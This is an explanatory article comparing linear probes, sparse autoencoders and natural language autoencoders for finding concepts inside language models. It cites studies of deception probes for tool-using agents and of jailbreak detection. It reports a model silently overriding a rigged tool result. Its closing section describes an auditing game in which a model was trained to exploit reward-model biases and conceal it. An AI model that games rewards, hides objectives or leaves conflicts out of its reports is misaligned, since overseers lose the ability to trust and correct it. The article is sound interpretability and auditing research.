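# Finding unknown concepts: the case for interpretability methods beyond linear probes

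## Linear probes and the methods that need no labels

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of it concerns large language models, which turn text into long lists of numbers, pass the numbers through dozens of layers, and predict the next word or word fragment. Researchers can read every number along the way, but a single number rarely has an obvious meaning, so they have built tools that translate the numbers into something people can use.

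A linear probe is trained on labelled examples of a concept that a researcher has named in advance, such as false statements, and then detects that concept in new inputs. Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders need no labels. They produce features or descriptions from the network's internal numbers, and a person looks through the output for anything of interest. Simple probes have beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting named concepts in large comparisons, and some researchers became less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders as a result. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that finding concepts nobody has specified is a separate task, and that sparse autoencoders suit it well.

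### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. In a language model, that piece is usually a token (a word or part of a word), and the numbers usually come from the residual stream, the running list that each layer reads and adds to. The list has a fixed length, d, so one can picture an activation as an arrow from the origin in d-dimensional space.

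Most of the methods rely on an assumption about these arrows called the linear representation hypothesis. In the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each concept has its own direction in the space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. If a passage carries "French" at strength 3 and "recipe" at strength 1, its activation is three times the French direction plus the recipe direction. The network may use a complicated process to work out that a passage is French, but the last step, from concepts to activation, has to be a sum. Elhage and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Networks consist largely of linear operations, and a neuron in the next layer can detect a direction in a single step, by taking an inner product (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results).

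### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought the term "probe" into use and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained the probes separately so that probing would not change the network.

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept and collects examples with and without it, labelled 1 and 0. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gathered 113 yes-or-no datasets of this kind. One asks whether a headline ran on a front page, another whether one sentence logically entails a second. The researcher then runs each example through the model and saves the activation x at a chosen layer and token. A fitting procedure looks for a list of d weights, w, and a single number, b, which give each activation a score:

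s = w·x + b

The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that the concept is present. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(the probability given to the correct label). This problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls this design, a logistic regression on one layer and one token, the best-studied form of activation probe.

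The last step is to set a threshold above which the probe outputs "present". Even a probe with a high overall score can miss many positive cases if the threshold is strict. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false claims made by AI agents that use tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen positive case scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases, and when it allowed them on 1%, the probe caught 18.9%.

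Before a probe is fitted, its labels already determine what it can detect. Alain and Bengio describe inserting probes as a way of asking whether a part of the model holds information about some factor, which they print as a blank that a person has to fill in. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this shortcoming under the heading "Properties must be pre-defined". He notes that researchers end up studying properties that already have annotated datasets, often in English only, and properties they expected to matter, which can bias their conclusions. He found one isolated attempt to loosen the restriction, in which Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) learned clusters that help to predict a property and found some categories that standard datasets do not annotate.

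Labels also define the concept that a probe detects. Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted to detect deception, which normally involves intent, but intent is hard to label, so they targeted statements that the model believes to be false. This target deliberately excludes deceptive intent and misleading statements that are true. Someone who uses the probe as a general deception detector will miss those cases.

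Probes also share a limit with other methods that only read activations. Good performance shows that a concept can be recovered from the activation, but not whether the network uses it. Belinkov reviews experiments in which researchers removed a property from the activations and found that performance on the original task did not always drop much.

### Sparse autoencoders

Describing what each neuron (one coordinate of an activation) responds to requires no labels, but it mostly fails to isolate concepts in language models because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Any one input contains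 few of the possible concepts, so the small overlaps between directions seldom do much harm.

They showed this in very small networks that had to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranging their directions in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which analyses the same kind of toy network, describes a regime between these extremes in which directions already overlap but the network still leaves out some concepts, which no tool that reads activations will recover.

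A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on activations collected from the model under study. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in simplified notation is:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + e)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It takes the activation x, subtracts an offset c, multiplies by a matrix E that has one row per feature, adds another offset e, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The result z lists how strongly each feature is active. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds everything up to give x̂, a rebuilt version of the activation. The set of columns is the SAE's dictionary, and it usually has many more entries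 than the activation has dimensions. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant that drops it and keeps only the K largest values in z, because the L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths that ought to stay large, and because K sets the number of active features directly.

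None of these formulas uses labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that established the method for language models, used only unlabelled activations and needed far less computing power than training the model itself. The dictionaries have since become very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations across 40 billion tokens, and 7% of its features were "dead", meaning that they had stopped activating.

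### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network stores three concepts in a plane, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). These directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, a triangular arrangement that also appeared in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. A researcher knows about the first concept and has used labelled examples of it to fit a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5, but nobody has labelled examples of the other two.

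The next input contains only the third concept, at strength 2. Its activation is 2 × (−0.5, −0.866) = (−1, −1.732). The probe's score is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, which the logistic function turns into 0.18, so the output is "absent". This is correct, but it gives the researcher no information about which concept the input did contain.

If we instead use a dictionary that holds all three directions, with its offsets at zero, its inner products with the activation are −1, −1 and 2. Setting the negatives to zero leaves 0, 0 and 2, and multiplying the third direction by 2 rebuilds the activation exactly. The active feature is one the researcher had neither labeled nor suspected. The table also covers other inputs to the same network.

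| Concepts in the input | Activation | Probe for the first concept | Dictionary readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 0.82, present | 2, 0, 0 |
| Second, at strength 2 | (−1, 1.732) | 0.18, absent | 0, 2, 0 |
| Third, at strength 2 | (−1, −1.732) | 0.18, absent | 0, 0, 2 |
| First and second, each at 2 | (1, 1.732) | 0.62, present | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three, each at 2 | (0, 0) | 0.38, absent | 0, 0, 0 |

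The probe gives the same output for the second concept as for the third, so its scores can't distinguish them. When two concepts are present, the dictionary measures each at half its true strength, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel and both tools detect nothing. Superposition, and any method that tries to undo it, works only if inputs with several concepts present are rare.

The example also supplies the dictionary's directions. A real SAE has to find them, and the sparsity term favors directions that can rebuild activations with less total feature strength. A dictionary of horizontal and vertical arrows could rebuild (−1, −1.732) too, but it would need two features, at strengths 1 and 1.732, so the L1 penalty would apply to 2.732 instead of 2. Sparsity doesn't guarantee meaningful features, however. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single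 active feature per input could rebuild every activation perfectly and have no interesting structure. A second probe, fitted for the third concept, would have caught the input just as well and would be simpler, provided somebody had thought of that concept and gathered examples.

### Putting names to features

In the plane example, the dictionary's output is only "feature 3 is active at strength 2", so someone still has to work out what feature 3 represents. The usual way is to look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Doing this by hand is infeasible for millions of features, so automatic naming uses a language model.

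Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for describing SAE features automatically. They ran their SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and their activation strengths, and prompted Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to describe the pattern. For one feature, the passages included "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the model described the pattern as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal. This cost about $200 per million features.

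A feature's name depends on which passages are used to produce it. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, they got specific names that didn't cover its weaker uses. When they sampled evenly across the whole range of strengths, some names became too vague to mean much. Features that depend on a long stretch of text are likely to get poor names, since the model is shown only 32 tokens at a time. Rare features are also a problem. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, and about 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's own training data, the share that never activated fell to 1%. Finding a rare concept therefore depends heavily on having the right text.

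Feature names need checking, and there are several ways to score them. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model uses only the name to predict how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the model gets the name and a mixture of passages and picks out those that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A name can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection if it captures a common word but misses the context in which that word activates the feature.

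The most worrying failure here is a name that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" scored highly, because the scoring method mostly rewarded covering the active cases and hardly penalised covering inactive ones. They expect this to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become narrower. In a search for unknown concepts, a strange and specific feature would then be listed under a familiar label and overlooked.

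Some features are easier to understand by their effects than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation, though the inputs that activated it had no simple pattern. Their intervention score handles such features by changing the feature while the model generates text and measuring whether that text makes the proposed name easier to guess.

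### Attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders

An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. A list of active features doesn't include this information. Researchers estimate the influences from gradients, the rates at which one quantity changes with another. The features often come from transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that use the activation at one layer to construct the output of a later one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a graph on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. They asked it for a calculation whose answer is 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which the model had computed while reading the question,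 outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The researchers chose the prompt and the output to explain, but the features came from the method. The features' names still come from the naming step, which can make mistakes.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no dictionary or separate naming step. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer that describes an activation h in text and a reconstructor that produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward. Training was unstable when both models started as unmodified copies of the original model, so the researchers first trained them on summaries, written by another Claude model,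 of the text that led up to each activation. This initial training brought the variance explained to 30 to 40%, and the finished NLAs reached 60 to 80%, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores zero. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model.

Readers can easily trust an NLA's output too much because it is easy to read. The training objective rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, whether or not that text is true or even legible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the NLA's starting point and a penalty for drifting from it to keep the text readable. The reconstructor can also succeed with a poor description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which texts from a closely related method identified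 the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes did better at classifying the same activations. A text can therefore identify an activation and still omit or garble what a reader wants to know. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, acknowledges that the explanations sometimes contain invented details, and that generating hundreds of tokens per activation takes too much computation to cover every token of a long transcript.

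### Three senses of "unknown"

A concept is known if the researcher can specify it before the analysis, and unknown if the analysis has to supply it. This definition covers three different situations. The evidence in later sections can be sorted by situation, and a result that supports the methods in one may do little to support them in another.

Often the concept is familiar, but nobody knew that it answers the question at hand. Peng and colleagues adopt this sense of "unknown" in the first footnote of their paper. Their example is a researcher who understands what surprise is but did not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline. An *unidentified answer* like this is comparatively easy to check. Once researchers have found surprise with an SAE, they can label the headlines for it and test the link directly, without activations. This sense is also the least demanding, since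 a researcher could in principle have tested a long list of familiar concepts or asked a language model for suggestions. An SAE is worth using only if it does better than that list.

An *unanticipated behaviour* is something a model does that nobody had thought to look for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The behaviour is surprising, but the concepts involved are ordinary. Anyone could see the language switch in the model's replies. The NLA helped by suggesting a possible cause, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

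In the most ambitious sense, an unknown concept is one that is new to humans. Elhage and colleagues allow for such concepts when they decline to define features as properties people can understand, since AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, might rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist would recognise at first. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts that seemed to go beyond human knowledge of chess from AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving positions that illustrate them. A probe cannot begin this kind of search, because the labels do not exist yet. Automatic naming also struggles, since a language model has to describe each feature in words people already have. Schut and colleagues taught the AlphaZero concepts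 through example positions.

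## The argument that finding concepts differs from detecting them

In early 2025, three tests compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods on concepts people had already named, and the simpler methods nearly always did better. The claim that SAEs are for finding concepts is largely a reply to these results, so its strength depends partly on what the tests measured.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on named concepts

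*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is the broadest of the three, with 113 yes-or-no datasets. The researchers fitted ordinary probes to last-token activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For the SAE probes, they passed the same activations through an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. They then picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those features alone. They hoped a classifier built on a few meaningful features would pick up fewer accidental patterns than one that could use every coordinate of the activation.

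To imitate how a practitioner would choose a probe, they then tried five standard methods on each dataset, kept the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. When they added SAE probes to the options, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain when there were few training examples, when the classes were imbalanced, or when some labels were deliberately flipped. On eight datasets whose test inputs differed from the training inputs, they often did worse than logistic regression. In one of these, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase.

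Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. With that change, SAE probes beat the ordinary last-token probe on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. Against a stronger ordinary probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from using a weak baseline.

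*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Steering changes a model's activations while it writes so that its reply includes a chosen concept. The tests used two Gemma models at two layers each, with 500 concepts for each pairing of model and layer, drawn from the automatic names of Gemma Scope features. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote texts expressing each concept, and the methods that needed labels got 144 training examples per concept. The detection tests included near misses, in which a word with several meanings appears in the wrong sense. For steering, a language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, answered the request and read fluently, and the combined score was low if the reply failed on any of these.

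| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature whose name matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

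Both SAE rows use the same dictionary and differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the feature. Detection was poor when they chose it by name, but close to the probe's when they chose it using labelled examples. The dictionary therefore often contained a feature that tracked the concept well under a different name, while the feature with the concept's name tracked it badly. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to automatic naming, which they say favours single words and misses more abstract concepts. This matters for discovery because a person using an SAE to find something new has only the names to go by, at least at first. The steering column also shows that probes don't always beat SAEs, since the linear probe steered worse than the SAE, and prompting did much better than either.

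The steering result has since improved. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts, to rename Gemma Scope features. They matched each feature to the tag it predicted best, kept the 50 strongest matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the sites, steering came close to the score that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, though it stayed below prompting. Features picked at random, with their original names, did about as badly as in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen used human labels to choose and name the successful features, so this is a result about known concepts. It suggests that bad names caused a good part of the earlier failure.

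In the third test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to comply when it should refuse. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. They also added harmless requests that look harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They expected the SAE to do better on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, for the same reason given in the study of 113 datasets.

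An ordinary linear probe did better than the SAE probes, reaching an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 SAE features could, but it transferred distinctly worse to the new jailbreaks than the ordinary probe did. Further training the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Because of this and the other negative results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several.

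### Why a reconstruction cannot hold more than the activation

There is a general reason to expect SAEs to lose at detection. An SAE computes its features z from the activation x and its reconstruction x̂ from z, and nothing else about the input enters along the way. Whatever z and x̂ reveal about a concept C must already be in x. In the notation of information theory, where I(C; x) measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about C,

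I(C; x̂) ≤ I(C; z) ≤ I(C; x)

In the earlier example, a network stores three concepts in a plane, in directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose that its SAE has learned only the first two directions. An input that contains the third concept at strength 2 has the activation (−1, −1.732). Its inner product with each of the two learned directions is −1, so the encoder sets both to zero and the reconstruction is (0, 0). An input with none of the three concepts also gives (0, 0), so no classifier can detect the third concept from the reconstruction. A probe fitted along the third direction on the original activation detects it easily.

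Peng and colleagues use this argument to explain the detection results, saying that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the activation. The inequality guarantees only that it holds no more. The amount lost depends on the concept, and for some concepts it may be close to nothing. The inequality also concerns the best possible classifier, whereas these tests used simple ones. An SAE probe can learn some functions that a linear probe can't, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. For example, two features that measure a number's positive part and its negative part add up to its absolute value, which is not a linear function of the number. One comment under the DeepMind post is therefore not quite right to argue that an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions open to a linear probe. An SAE probe can beat a linear probe on some datasets, and occasionally one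 does.

To measure how much useful information the SAE discarded, Smith and colleagues fitted linear probes to its reconstructions. On familiar kinds of request, these probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations. On the unfamiliar jailbreaks, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower when the SAE was trained further on chat.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

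Peng and colleagues circulated their reply in June 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They accept the negative results and point out that the failed tasks all take a known concept as input. In detection, steering, and attempts to make a model unlearn a dangerous subject, the researcher specifies the concept at the start. Other methods can use the same input more directly. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept, and a prompt names it.

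In the tasks where SAEs have done well, the output is a concept. Peng and colleagues discuss two such tasks in detail: finding which concepts in a collection of texts predict an outcome, and finding which concepts a model represents while it completes a rhyme or adds two numbers. Both have far too many conceivable answers to test each one. An SAE's dictionary narrows them to some thousands of candidates that are specific enough to be worth testing.

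A researcher who has 10,000 headlines and wants to know what makes people click first runs every headline through the SAE and records how strongly each feature is active. She then selects the features whose strength rises or falls with the click rate, and a language model names each one based on the headlines that activate it most. If a feature is named "expresses surprise", a language model or a person marks each headline for surprise, and she tests whether the marks predict clicks.

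This last step is the basis for the paper's main claim that discovery, unlike detection, can tolerate bad features. For example, the "living room" feature fails as a detector on French text. In a search, it only has to be active often enough for somebody to think of living rooms, and whoever then marks the texts will mark the French ones correctly. An unreliable feature can suggest a sound hypothesis, and an unsound hypothesis should fail when the marks don't predict anything.

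Peng and colleagues anticipate that some readers will accept the distinction but still think the most important problems, such as controlling what a model does, involve known concepts. On that view, SAEs would be good at a secondary task. Peng and colleagues also don't claim that SAEs will always underperform on known concepts, and they cite several recent results in which SAEs did well on them.

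### What the final check misses

The check is good at catching feature names that suggest a relationship that isn't there. It helps much less with true relationships that the search misses before the check or discards because of it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, a single feature identified Italian items with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher with that feature at the top of her list would label her texts for researchers' names, find that the labels predict nothing, and discard a correct finding about Italy. She could avoid this by reading the texts that activate the feature, but she would first have to suspect that the name was wrong.

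Another problem is that some features will pass by chance, because searching a dictionary means running thousands of statistical tests. Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features, a modest size, and none has any real connection with clicks. If the researcher accepts every feature with a p-value below 0.05, she should expect about 819 (16,384 × 0.05) to pass by chance. If 20 features did have a real connection and all of them passed, about 98% of her list would still be false positives. With a dictionary of a million features, she should expect about 50,000 chance findings. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003.

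A threshold this strict requires more data. A feature whose correlation with the click rate is 0.05 is weak but could matter to a publisher. It has an even chance of passing the uncorrected threshold of 0.05 with about 1,500 headlines, but needs about 8,700 for an even chance of passing the corrected one. Researchers can reduce the number needed by splitting the headlines in two, using the first half to pick the 20 most promising features, and testing only those on the second half. The threshold is then 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If the feature is among the 20, it has an even chance of passing with about 3,650 headlines in the second half.

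The second half has to be fresh, even if the texts are marked. If the name is accurate, the marks for "expresses surprise" will largely match the feature's own activity, including whatever coincidence put the feature on the list. Marking the same headlines again can reveal an inaccurate name, but new headlines are needed to rule out coincidence. A probe for a concept chosen in advance avoids this problem because it involves a single test.

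### When the dictionary lacks the concept

The check cannot help with a concept that is missing from the list. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post by Smith and colleagues, made this point when discussing its results. He thought that most of the attractive uses of SAEs lie in discovery, and that finding things nobody had thought of remained promising. But he also took the large gap on harmful intent as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept inside the model or because the SAEs were bad. In the second case discovery would suffer too, because someone relying on the dictionary to suggest concepts they had not thought of would find no feature for harmful intent.

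Smith and colleagues list several possible causes without settling on one. The dictionary may lack some of the directions it needs, or it may represent misleading cues just as well as relevant ones. Harmful intent, as the dataset builders understood it, may also be a mixture of many things that depends on their values, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for it. Training the SAE further on chat made the best single feature noticeably better at the task. This points towards the dictionary, because the extra training would not have helped if the concept were the only obstacle.

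Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to reading the test this way. He argued that even an SAE that split activations into meaningful parts with nothing missing might not produce probes that generalise better to new kinds of input. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that would be just as open if no SAE were involved. He has a point about the comparison of 20 features with a full probe. But no single feature fit the training data, and that result is harder to dismiss because people search a dictionary one feature at a time. Someone browsing this one would at best have found fragments of harmful intent, and would have had to notice that they belonged together.

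The same team did discover a flaw in its own dataset. While building it, the team looked at which features best separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and a feature for question marks ranked near the top, because all the harmful examples were instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. A classifier could have scored well by looking for questions, so the team cleaned up the data before running the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. Nobody had suspected the flaw, and the team wasn't sure it would have found it with linear probes alone, short of reading through the examples by hand. This is the clearest success for discovery in any of the three tests, although the concept found was a punctuation mark, and the method did not produce a single feature for harmful intent.

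### Probes and language models as discovery tools

Labels are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. Wu and colleagues report that each synthetic example cost them less than $0.00006, and they released training data for all 16,000 or so concepts on the Gemma Scope list. At 144 examples per concept, the full set comes to less than $140. They used these examples to build a labelled dictionary about as large as an SAE's, and anyone can add a concept to it without retraining the rest. The remaining difficulty is getting a good list of concepts. Their list came from SAE features, so the experiment doesn't show that an SAE is unnecessary.

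A language model can also propose the list. A researcher could give it a few hundred headlines with their click rates, ask for 200 possible explanations, and label the headlines for each one. Peng and colleagues count this as working with known concepts, because an expert or a language model has to come up with them beforehand. But the researcher didn't know them, and for her they are as much an output as the concepts an SAE finds. If "known" includes whatever a language model can suggest, the distinction no longer helps in choosing a method, and the methods have to be compared by which produces the better list. Peng and colleagues do cite evidence that SAE-based hypotheses beat those from prompting a language model.

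Probes can also help discover concepts without concept labels. A researcher can train a probe to tell two collections of text apart, using only the collection each text came from as its label, and then look at which words and passages score highest. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives an example. One dataset mixed texts written by people with texts by ChatGPT, and a single SAE feature separated them with an AUROC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe, trained on the same dataset, over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it also scored punctuation highest.

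In another dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature kept flagging plainly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe had also flagged many of the wrong labels. But the SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because the probe was trained on the wrong labels and the SAE was trained without labels.

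In both datasets, the researchers used the SAE first and the probe second. It is easier to find something with a probe when one already knows it is there, so these replications show that the probe could have led to the discovery, but not whether it would have. The researchers also mention that a probe gives only one direction, which blends everything that distinguishes the two collections, while an SAE can list the differences separately. If the human and ChatGPT texts had differed in punctuation, tone and spelling, the highest-scoring tokens for a probe might have reflected only the strongest of these differences.

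Another comment under the DeepMind post compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. Clustering is useful for a first look, but it often divides the data in ways the user wouldn't have chosen, and a supervised method will probably do better once there is a hypothesis. The commenter doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, or that skip the compute-heavy step of training a dictionary. Whether they do is probably the most important open question about the argument, and the comparisons on named concepts don't help answer it.

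### Separating concepts without labels

Marks guesses that only about 35% of interpretability's value comes from problems nobody anticipated. He thinks its main value lies in supervising parts of a model's reasoning that no available data isolates. His example is SHIFT, a method he helped develop for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier.

Suppose a classifier reads short biographies and predicts each person's profession, and in its training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier can succeed by using either profession or gender, and we can't determine which from the training data. Gender is a familiar concept that anybody would suspect, but a probe for gender trained on these biographies might detect profession instead, because the two coincide in every example. With SHIFT, a person looks through the features the classifier relies on, judges which concern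 gender, and switches those off. This is possible because the sparse autoencoder learned its features from ordinary text, in which gender and profession don't always coincide.

SHIFT doesn't fit the division between inputs and outputs well. The concept is known from the start, yet the SAE does something a probe can't do with the same data. This suggests that the distinction may instead be between concepts we have labels to isolate and concepts we don't. The second group includes unknown concepts and some familiar ones.

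The evidence for SHIFT is weaker than the argument for it. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well on the same task, and Marks concedes that this makes him less confident that SHIFT will succeed on harder ones. Another reader doubted that the problem would come up in practice, since anyone willing to put so much work into interpretability could instead improve the data, for instance by finding biographies of female professors. Marks offers a harder case, in which a model might report either what it believes to be true or what it expects its human judge to believe. The two answers are the same whenever the judge is right, and when the judge is wrong, the judge can't supply the correct label, so more data from the same judge would not distinguish them.

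### What the division of labour predicts

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the results, based on a handful of failures and two successes that they describe in detail. The distinction will fit those cases, so a better test is whether its predictions hold for new ones.

The argument implies that even improved SAEs should not outperform probes at detecting concepts with good labels. The evidence so far is consistent with this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in detection that was not statistically significant. If a later SAE outperformed probes across a broad set of named concepts, Peng and colleagues' explanation for the failures of SAEs would need revising.

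The more important prediction is about discovery. Researchers could take one question, such as what distinguishes the requests a model refuses, and give the same budget to an SAE, a language model that proposes explanations, a probe trained to separate refused requests from the rest, and a person who reads examples. The budget should include training the SAE, unless a public one will do. They would check every proposed concept on fresh data, then count how many each method got right and how many only that method found. If the argument is correct, the SAE should find confirmed concepts that the other methods miss. If the other methods regularly find the same concepts, finding concepts will still be a different task from detecting them, but there will be little reason to use an SAE for it.

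It also matters which concepts SAEs find. The flaws they revealed in these tests (question marks, full stops, bad grammar labels) were useful to know about but fairly simple. People who hope to use SAEs to examine models for dangerous behaviour need them to find concepts more like harmful intent. If an SAE found more simple concepts than any rival method but kept missing ones like harmful intent, that would weaken the argument for the use its defenders care about most.

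## Audits of models given a hidden objective

Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary model contains, so it is hard to judge whether unsupervised tools can find something as complex as harmful intent in one. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model and ask people who know nothing about it to find it. Anthropic ran such a test in March 2025. Since then, researchers there and elsewhere have repeated it with other tools, a different model, and AI systems as the investigators.

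### How an auditing game works

An alignment audit is an open-ended investigation of a model for objectives or behaviours that its developers did not want. In an auditing game, one team trains such an objective into a model. Other teams then investigate the model without knowing what the objective is, and someone who knows the objective marks their reports. An ordinary audit has no known answer to mark against, so when an auditor finds nothing wrong, they may have missed a problem or there may have been none.

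Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If the reward model overrates a useless habit, the chatbot picks up the habit. For the 2025 game, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to seek high scores by exploiting such errors and to hide that it was doing so.

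Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the team invented 52 biases for the model to learn. The team added documents to its training text about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which claimed that all reward models share these biases. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. A more dangerous one was a dislike of answers that tell the user to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52, leaving five as a check. A model that has learned only the 47 habits should ignore those five, but a model whose objective is high scores should act on them too, because its training text described them.

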